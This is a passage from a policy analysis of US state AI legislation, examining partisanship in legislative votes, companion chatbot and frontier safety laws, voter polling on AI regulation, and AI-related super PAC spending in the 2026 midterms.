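party difference = |(D yes − D no) − (R yes − R no)| / 2

Parinandi and colleagues' "party unity" score is the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes on a bill. Despite the name, a high score means that the parties are united against each other. The score is 1 if every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, and 0 if both parties support the bill at the same rate. If 90 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans vote yes, it is 0.3.

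On this measure, partisanship grew about 0.08 a year faster on AI votes than on other votes. AI votes were less partisan than average at first but more partisan by 2022. The difference in growth barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers did not claim to know its cause. It also depends on a small number of bills, only four of them from 2020.

In a separate analysis, the researchers studied which states adopted AI laws at all. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to do so, but this result did not meet the same threshold. Higher unemployment and inflation went with fewer new laws, perhaps because legislators avoided a subject that reminded worried voters of lost jobs. The inflation result is hard to interpret because the researchers used the national rate, which was the same for every state in a given year and could therefore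 reflect anything else that happened that year.

### Two budgets among the AI bills

The list of consumer-protection bills includes two Washington state budgets, SB 5092 and SB 5693. The Washington State Legislature's final report on SB 5092 (2021) describes an omnibus operating budget that funds state agencies, human services, natural resources and education. SB 5693 revised that budget a year later, according to the legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 5693* (2022).

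A clause on AI in SB 5092 gave the state's chief information officer $12,000 to convene a work group on software that makes or supports government decisions. The group had to consider when agencies should be barred from using such software and how to check it for discrimination. The Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021) shows that the group held ten meetings and examined a prison system's risk scores, which affected about 27,000 adults at any one time.

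That clause was a tiny part of the budget legislators voted on. The budget came to $59.193 billion (Washington Research Council, *Operating budget conference report would appropriate $59.193 billion in 2021–23*), so the work group received about one dollar in every 4.9 million. The section that contains the clause is mostly about other things, including $23 million for Microsoft 365 licences and money for a map of natural hazards (*Washington SB 5092 (2021-22), Sec 151 ("For the Consolidated Technology Services Agency")*, 2021, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies).

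Democrats held 57 of the 98 seats in the Washington House. FastDemocracy's *Making 2021-2023 fiscal biennium operating appropriations* (2021) records that the House first passed SB 5092 by 57 to 41 and approved the final version by 57 to 40, with the same 57 members in favour both times. The House passed the final version of SB 5693 by 57 to 41. These tallies match the parties' seat counts, so both budgets almost certainly passed on party lines.

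Republicans had many reasons to vote no that had nothing to do with AI. The 2021 budget assumed that the state would adopt a capital gains tax, which the Washington Research Council expected to raise $415 million over two years. In 2022 the Washington Policy Center reported the end of the session under the headline *Legislative session adjourns after passage of largest spending plan in state history*.

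A separate Washington bill, SB 5116, gives a better idea of what a few Republicans thought about AI. It would have set rules for how government agencies buy and use automated decision systems. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021) shows that all four sponsors were Democrats. According to the Washington State Legislature, the two members of a Senate committee who signed the minority report, including the committee's senior Republican, moved the bill on "without recommendation" rather than asking colleagues to reject it. The bill later died in the budget committee, and the Office of Privacy and Data Protection (2023) explained that it led to the work group in SB 5092. Two senators are little evidence about a whole party, but they were responding to a bill about AI.

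### How much the budgets could change the estimates

Parinandi and colleagues do not say which chamber's vote they used for each budget, so nobody can correct their estimate exactly from the published article. A rough calculation shows that the error could be large. The consumer-protection models contain 1,710 legislator-votes. If Republicans cast 40 percent of them, or 684, and voted yes at the predicted rate of 84 percent, they would have cast about 109 no votes.

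If the study used the final House votes, 81 of those 109 Republican no votes came from the Washington budgets. Without those two bills, Republicans would have voted no only 28 times in 603, and the gap between the parties would shrink from about 16 points to about 5. If the study used the Senate votes, in which about 41 members voted no, the gap would shrink to about 11 points. The study's models also account for ideology and conditions in each state, so these figures only show how much two bills can matter in a list this short.

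The models' other adjustments don remove the problem. Some account for certain bills being more popular than others, but the models still estimate one party effect for all consumer-protection bills, and a budget that splits the parties completely raises that estimate. In a further check, the researchers calculated the margin of error by bill, which makes the result more cautious but doesn't change what the legislators were voting on.

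The budgets probably exaggerate the trend as well, because they date from 2021 and 2022. The study's table has eight entries for 2021 and seven for 2022. If each year's budget had a party difference of 1 and the other entries averaged 0.2, the budget would raise that year's average by about 0.1. That could account for roughly half of the extra growth in partisanship the study found.

The table also has smaller problems. It lists the Idaho bill as HB 119, but the state's law on pretrial risk scores was HB 118. This may be only a misprint. Three entries are resolutions, which are easier to support than laws because they impose no duties on companies.

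A party gap would probably remain without the two budgets, because Colorado's insurance law, also on the list, divided the parties on its own. The best correction would be to drop the budgets, rerun the models and report the results separately for each bill. AGORA partly solves the problem by separating AI clauses from the long laws that contain them. This helps researchers study the text, but they can't split the vote in the same way.

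### AI laws since 2023

Budgets also inflate more recent counts of AI laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 were budgets or other spending laws. Using the whole list to compare the parties would repeat on a larger scale the mistake with the Washington budgets. Hayden wrote the paper for the Institute for Family Studies, one of the groups that asked the Senate in September to preserve state laws.

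Only 33 of the 276 laws (12 percent) contained rules specifically for those who develop or deploy AI, and those 33 came from 12 states. Far more dealt with deepfakes or with government's own use of AI. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, found in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that 48 percent of the AI laws enacted that year addressed deepfakes and another 14 percent regulated only the public sector.

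Hayden concludes that states are approaching a consensus on transparency, safety and accountability, which fairly describes the subjects they choose. His count also undermines the claim that states have imposed hundreds of conflicting rules on companies. But it is weaker evidence that states agree on regulating AI companies, because most legislatures have not passed a law that does so. Almost nobody defends fake sexual images of children, and banning them places little burden on most AI developers.

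The pace of legislation held up fairly well in 2026 despite Trump's executive order. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts data centre laws separately and found 28. The number of states that had enacted a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the 21 states without one were still in session.

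Brennen found no simple pattern in which states held back from enacting AI laws. Of that year's trifectas, about 61 percent of the Republican ones (14 of 23) and 69 percent of the Democratic ones (11 of 16) had enacted an AI law, so two more Republican states would have closed the gap. California was not yet among the 11, but its governor signed several AI laws in September, which raises the Democratic share to at least 75 percent. States without a new law had more federal broadband money at stake on average, but California accounted for much of that difference.

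The executive order may have influenced which subjects states chose, since they were active on child safety and data centres, both of which it exempts. Brennen points out that these subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. For the first time, both Republican-run and Democratic-run states restricted data centres or increased oversight of them. Alabama required regulators to review contracts with very large electricity users, Idaho limited the water that data centres can buy for cooling, and Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment.

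Later totals don't suggest that states lost interest. On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that opposed Florida's chatbot bill, announced a review of the year's legislation. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) described states' interest as bipartisan. The group has a reason to emphasise the growth in state regulation, since it can use that growth to argue for a single federal rule.

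### Who sponsors AI bills and which ones pass

The two parties often pass similar laws without writing them together. Brennen found that 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in the first half of 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same as 32 percent in 2025. Counting only primary sponsors, who take main responsibility for a bill, the share fell from 11 to 7 percent. Yet Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Republican Nebraska and Democratic Connecticut both regulated prices that software adjusts automatically.

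Democrats introduce more state AI bills than Republicans do. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, studied 260 measures from 2025 for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Democrats introduced 173 of them, Republicans introduced 84, and three were joint. Democrats hold fewer than half of all state legislative seats, so the gap per legislator is wider, at roughly two and a half to one. Most of the sweeping bills on AI developers came from Democrats, while members of both parties proposed bans on election deepfakes and sexual images of children.

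Sponsorship shows who wanted to lead on a subject but doesn't measure how many members would vote for the bill. In Illinois, for example, Republicans voted for AI laws that Democrats had sponsored. In a state where one party has a trifecta, members of the other party may also expect to achieve more by supporting the majority's bill than by writing their own.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later Brookings study, compares how often different kinds of bill passed, using 386 bills up to October 2025. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", 39 percent had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals passed least often. The researchers suspect that governance bills do well because they mostly set up institutions, which few legislators oppose on principle. Many early state laws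 created study groups, which fits this explanation.

These passage rates depend heavily on which bills a researcher includes. The earlier Brookings study counted 22 AI measures passed by June 27, 2025, while Brennen counted 121 AI laws by July 1. Brookings also found that none of 53 bills on intimate images or child sexual abuse had become law by June 27, while MultiState counted 65 deepfake laws over the whole year. The different dates can't explain gaps this large. The Brookings figures are therefore more useful for comparing subjects within its list than for estimating how often AI bills pass.

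Denford and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions shared by states where bills stalled. One combination was a Democratic governor in a state that otherwise leaned Republican. They suggest that Republican legislators there might block a bill to deny the governor a victory. That would be a familiar tactic, but the researchers inferred the motive and did not test it.

In a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024, bills with larger coalitions were much more likely to pass, as were bills whose sponsors were aligned with the governor. The sponsor's party had little effect by itself. This is compatible with a party gap in roll calls, because a sponsor from either party can start with a majority in a state that party controls. The link between coalition size and passage doesn't prove that recruiting more allies helps a bill pass, since a bill that already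 looks likely to succeed will attract more allies.

### Agreement on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are the clearest case of both parties passing laws on the same AI product. Only California and New York enacted such laws in 2025. By July 2026, according to Brennen, six more laws had come from states with Democratic trifectas and eight from states with Republican ones. Those states are 38 percent of Democratic trifectas and 35 percent of Republican ones. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted 12 states instead of 14, probably because it used a narrower definition.

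Most of the new chatbot laws build on California's and New York's, requiring warnings that the chatbot is not human and setting rules on self-harm and sexual content. Georgia's SB 540 also covers chatbots built into other platforms, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article from Engine, a group that represents start-ups.

The parties disagree more about how to control children's access than about warnings. Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong age checks and parental supervision. The agreement on warnings may therefore be superficial. But both parties want a law that restricts the product, and 14 states have passed one despite the disagreement.

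Texas's 2025 law, HB 149, covers more than chatbots. It bans AI that encourages self-harm, harm to others or crime, and limits the use of biometric data to train commercial AI. Hayden notes that it also protects companies from liability if they fix a violation or follow certain governance requirements. It does not require developers to publish how they would prevent a catastrophe. The law shows that a Republican legislature will regulate AI companies, as long as the rules prohibit specific harmful uses.

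### Whether the agreement extends to frontier safety

No Republican trifecta has enacted a frontier safety law. As of October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois, all of which had Democratic trifectas. If three laws fell at random among the 39 states with a trifecta, all three would be in Democratic states about 6 percent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The three laws are also not independent, because New York and Illinois borrowed from states that acted earlier.

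Party control alone doesn't explain which states have passed such a law, however, because 13 of the 16 Democratic trifectas have not passed one either. Connecticut adopted only one part of the New York and California approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. It left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

Votes inside the legislatures give a more mixed picture. The table compares frontier and chatbot bills by what each tally implies about the parties.

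| Bill | Main subject | Vote | What the tally implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier safety | Senate, 29–8 | Nearly party-line voting is possible |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Frontier safety | Almost unanimous | Most Republicans voted yes |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Frontier and child safety | House committee, 8–0 | No recorded opposition, but no vote by the full House |
| Florida SB 482, 2026 | Companion chatbots | Senate, 35–2 | No more than two members of either party voted no |
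| New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors, 2026 | Companion chatbots | Unanimous | Both parties voted yes |

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so they could have supplied every yes vote. If all eight opponents were Republicans, at most two Republicans supported the bill. California's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, also passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it.

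Illinois is better evidence of agreement between the parties. Republicans hold about a third of the seats in each chamber, so an almost unanimous vote must have included most of them. They voted for a stronger law than California's, with yearly outside audits. But their party could not have stopped the bill, so they gave up little by voting for it. The vote shows that most Illinois Republicans did not object to frontier regulation enough to oppose it in public, but not that they would have put such a bill on the agenda if they had been in charge.

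The best test would be a close vote on a frontier bill in a Republican-majority legislature. Utah came nearest to holding one, but its bill stalled after the committee vote, and the White House had lobbied against it. That opposition also makes the overall comparison between frontier and chatbot bills unfair, because a Republican legislator took a greater political risk by supporting a frontier bill than a child-safety bill. The lack of frontier laws from Republican legislatures could therefore reflect legislators' own views, pressure from Washington or a few leaders' control of the agenda.

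On the current record, agreement on chatbots has carried over to frontier safety among Republican legislators in Illinois, but not among Republican state governments. Chatbot legislation could link the two subjects directly. In July 2026, California legislators were considering a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them. If Republican states copied that idea, they would be requiring the kind of testing that frontier laws do, but to protect children rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

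## What polls of voters and officials show

Polls give some evidence of whether voters wanted the AI laws their state legislators passed and whether they would notice if those laws disappeared, which roll calls can't show. But reports about polls often fail to distinguish four things. Concern is how worried people are about AI. General support is whether they want government to regulate it. Specific support is whether they want a particular rule once they know its drawbacks. Salience is how much AI affects their vote, since a voter can worry about AI and want strict rules but still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

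### Concern about AI

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican share had fallen 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31 percent in 2021.

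The parties were further apart by September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar gap in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Neither pollster repeated Pew's question, so these figures can't measure the change exactly. But the parties may have been equally concerned in 2025 only because their trends crossed then.

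People worry more about other workers than about themselves. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of workers in a Gallup poll the month before worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, though that was up 7 points from a year earlier.

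Concern about catastrophe is also widespread. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It is less clear how many people put this fear first. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose their two greatest concerns, and 44 percent chose "safety and security", which covered scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Like a vote on a package, this result doesn't show which part people had in mind.

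### Support for regulation in general

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) report university surveys on whether government is doing too little. Fox News (2026) asked which goal regulation should put first. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether there should be more regulation.

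| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 | Six days ending October 5, 2026; registered voters | Want stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
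| Navigator Research | October 2026; national survey | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October 2026; 2,980 Americans | Government is doing "too little" to regulate AI | 86% | 68% |

Republican support ranges from 53 to 77 percent, and wording probably explains much of the difference. Fox asked people to choose between protecting the public and innovation, and few people will say that innovation matters more. Someone who thinks existing laws protect the public could choose protection without wanting new laws. To express support in the Annenberg poll, a Republican had to say that government has fallen short while a Republican is president.

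In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September 2026 survey of 1,074 likely voters, 64 percent said government needed to regulate AI, while 26 percent preferred to let the free market decide. AI companies can't count on their customers to take their side, since 73 percent of daily AI users in the survey by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin thought government was doing too little.

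It is less clear whether the parties are moving apart on regulation. The share of Republicans who agreed that government does too little was 15 points higher in October than in the Annenberg survey that spring, but the two surveys used different panels and grouped independents differently. Navigator gives a better comparison because it asked twice whether people wanted more regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans did in December 2025. Ten months later, support had risen 11 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, which widened the gap from 4 points to 13. Party subgroups in such polls are small, so some of that change could be due to chance.

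### Specific measures and their costs

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, ran the poll that came closest to testing support for a federal licensing bill. On June 10 and 11, 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their wide release. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported such a process.

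That wording leaves out what a legislator would have to defend, such as the cost of expert staff, the delay to new products and the power to refuse a release. The review it describes could end in a ban or in a letter of advice. Eight days before the poll began, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily, so some Republicans may have had his approach in mind. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but people may simply have liked the word "bipartisan".

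Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that the argument about China, which opponents of state AI laws often use, persuades few voters by itself. However, voters who favour careful development could still disagree about legal requirements such as audits or licences.

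*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. A proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying these features at random let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

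People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The margin was smaller than in the Fox polls, partly because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 percent of the time. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won roughly 61 percent of the time, calculated from the published figures. That figure covers all seven countries and includes people who failed an attention check, whose answers pull it towards 50. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Even so, a 61–39 majority is easier to reverse than the 80–19 majority Fox found in May.

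### Three polls on local data centres

Wording can change the apparent size of a majority without changing many opinions. Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area in a Gallup poll published in May 2026. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey completed less than two months earlier found that 49 percent opposed new data centres nearby, 30 percent were neutral and 21 percent were in favour. Among those who were not neutral, 70 percent were opposed, the same share as in Gallup's poll.

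Gallup's figure is a better guide to a referendum in which everyone has to choose, while Annenberg's better shows how many residents already have a view. A campaign by either side could win over the neutral 30 percent.

The difference from an earlier Navigator poll is harder to explain by wording. In that poll, from December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 36 percent favoured a local data centre, 32 percent opposed one and 32 percent were unsure. Only 47 percent of those who took a side were opposed. Most people had heard little or nothing about data centres at the time, so opposition probably grew quickly as they learned more. Navigator's use of an opt-in online panel may also have affected the result.

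Some voters who oppose a data centre in their own community don't support a general limit on building them. In October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats but only 43 percent of Republicans supported limiting data-centre construction, according to 商傳媒. In November's exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community. Republican legislators therefore have more support for giving local governments a veto than for a statewide ban.

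### State, federal or international control

Agreement on regulation weakens when pollsters ask who should do it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. When Fox offered more choices in December 2025, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, as Balara reports.

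The two results are closer than they look because Fox split the federal government into two answers, which together drew 35 percent. Among people who chose any part of government, 57 percent chose a federal one. In May, when Fox let voters assign responsibility to several bodies, 51 percent gave a great deal to the federal government and 39 percent to the states.

None of these questions was about preemption. Someone can want the federal government to lead and still want states to be free to go further, as they could if federal law set only minimum standards. That person might oppose both the 2025 moratorium and a system with no federal law. Polls that make people choose between state and federal control can't identify these voters, who may be the most likely to accept the current versions of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts.

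International coordination divides the parties more clearly. In Fox News's May poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and the same share of Republicans favoured independence. The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg also found no clear American preference between national and international rules, while respondents in five of the other six countries preferred international ones. The even split in the Fox poll is therefore unlikely to be due to its wording.

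### Trust in regulators and companies

In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely reason is that Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. The parties had already switched places by March 2025, when a Pew survey of 3,605 adults found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that more Democrats trusted the European Union than their own country to regulate AI.

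Democrats therefore want more regulation from a government they increasingly distrust. They might support a federal licensing agency in principle but not want Trump's appointees to run it. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, many Republicans may have the same objection. Independent bodies could avoid some of this distrust. In the Navigator Research survey, 48 percent of people included independent experts among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 33 percent included a new federal agency. That result favours independent verifiers, like those in the July FRONTIER Act, but it doesn't show who people think should choose them.

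Opinions of AI companies are also becoming more partisan. Pew found almost no party difference in 2024, when about 6 in 10 in each party lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. In 2026, 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats lacked that confidence. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar change in the Axios Harris poll, an annual ranking of company reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

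The Axios Harris poll included Anthropic for the first time in 2026 and found a gap of only 1 point. The company's dispute with the Trump administration may have improved its standing among Democrats. If voters come to see most AI companies as Republican allies, a bill that restricts them could look partisan even if its text would have satisfied both parties a few years earlier.

Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. Rasmussen reported a significant Democratic lead in September. The AP-NORC poll a few days later found that 23 percent of respondents trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, according to Labow. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party, and a question without that option would have forced many of them to choose.

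### Local officials and professionals

Officials' opinions have changed quickly too. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators only before ChatGPT's release. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected county, city and township officials before and after the release, with 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

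The share of officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. Hatz and colleagues can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but the size of the increase suggests that officials' views were not fixed.

Democrats and Republicans in the survey had similar expectations of what AI would do but disagreed more about policy. Among officials, 72 percent supported regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Only 52 percent favoured auditing hiring software for bias, and 58 percent opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to AI. More than half felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, which may have made them easier to persuade. The results are dated because the second wave came before any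 state had passed a frontier safety law.

The seven-country experiment compared ordinary citizens with an "elite" of highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other respondents, and a stronger preference for government over company control. If American legislators resemble this group, they may underestimate how much voters care about safety. But the comparison was exploratory and pooled all seven countries, and the elite group was not a sample of public officials.

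Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left–right ideology did not shape people's preferences. They measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and government's responsibilities. Those questions don't measure loyalty to a party or its president, so the finding is consistent with the party gaps in American polls.

### How much AI matters to voters

AI was a low priority for voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, ranking last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had campaigned against when he ran for Congress. The result is more believable because the sponsor had good reason to hope for a higher ranking.

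When Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August to name the country's most important problem, 22 percent chose the economy and jobs. AI was not among the 14 problems listed in the results, though some of the 7 percent who gave other answers may have named it. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue and 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

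AI nevertheless became a higher priority in polls by Navigator Research, which asked people to choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. That put it level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation at 61 percent. Someone who includes AI among five issues may still never base a vote on it. The share rose while AI agents' attacks on companies were in the news, and it may fall if there are no further incidents.

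In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. The figure was almost the same for Democratic and Republican staff. Staff who believe voters will ignore a vote on AI have less reason to press for one or to warn their bosses against trading AI rules for something else.

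Data centres had more influence on voters than that forecast implied. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. Either their opposition was too weak to change their vote, or their candidates shared it.

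### Whether voters follow party leaders

Voters can adopt an opinion because their party's leaders hold it. Political scientists call the signal from leaders a party cue. Researchers could test how a party cue affects opinions on AI by telling a random half of respondents that Trump supports mandatory audits and the other half that he opposes them. None of the polls described above did this.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes closer to testing how partisans respond when their leader endorses a policy, but its experiment was about misuse of AI. The researchers told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans discounted bad news about their own side.

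Hatz and colleagues cite studies on subjects other than AI suggesting that, on polarised issues, people tend to adopt their party leaders' positions and rely less on the substance of the arguments. Agreement between voters would therefore be fragile if leaders took opposing sides on AI. The effect may be weaker while AI remains less polarised than immigration or taxes.

The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but far larger than the 24-point gap on whether government had done too little. The question wasn't an experiment, and much of the gap probably reflects what people think of Trump and Harris in general.

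Republicans had not simply copied Trump's position on AI by September 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from 1,007 likely voters, shows that 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, while 42 percent believed that Trump put innovation first. Forty percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure, while 77 percent approved of his performance as president. The page lists no sponsor, so the results deserve some caution. Still, they fit the Navigator polls, in which Republican support for more regulation barely changed during a year when Trump was fighting state AI laws.

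Many Republicans may not have known where Trump stood. Those who followed the subject also heard Republicans such as DeSantis, Hawley and Cox argue for AI rules. If the party's leaders united against regulation, their cue to voters would be much clearer than it has been so far.

### What opinion implies for durability

A politician who openly campaigned to repeal AI safety rules would defy majorities in both parties. But AI is a low priority for voters, so repeal carries less political risk, especially if it is one clause in a budget or a bill that also protects children. Few voters would learn about the clause, and many who disliked it would still vote on the economy. Legislators could attract even less attention by leaving a law in place and cutting the staff who enforce it.

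Majority support for AI regulation doesn't protect a particular law, because some voters who tell pollsters they want more regulation would accept a child-safety law in place of California's SB 53. To learn whether voters would defend SB 53, a pollster would need to describe its duties and costs, offer a specific replacement, and ask whether people would vote against a legislator who accepted the replacement.

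Most of the trends cover less than two years, and in that time trust in the federal government to regulate AI shifted from one party's supporters to the other's. Support for regulation has been steadier, but almost all the evidence since ChatGPT's release comes from before companies and consumers had much experience of frontier safety laws. Repeating the same questions after a change of president, or after a law has delayed a product that many people wanted, would give better evidence of whether that support lasts.

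## Elections, campaign money and changes of party control

AI ranked low among voters' priorities in 2026, but both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on that year's elections, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

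### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light AI regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites federal filings that show $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network backs Democrats through its Think Big committee and Republicans through American Mission.

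Public First wants stronger safeguards. It has a committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Public First and the rival network therefore both rely on people with a financial interest in AI, and their fight is partly a dispute within the industry.

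Each network has an arm for each party, but AI money as a whole was already dividing along party lines. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) found that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

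The two networks spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge reports that by late October they had spent $50.7 million there and had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC's win rate a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that reported winning about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on a certain winner may still buy goodwill in Congress, but the win doesn't show that voters liked the donor's policy.

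### What the adverts talked about

Campaigns advertise on subjects they expect to move votes, so their adverts are evidence of which issues matter to voters. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member running for Congress, because he had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Yet it attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company, and Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. If its strategists had thought that writing the law would lose him votes among Manhattan Democrats, they could have attacked him for that instead.

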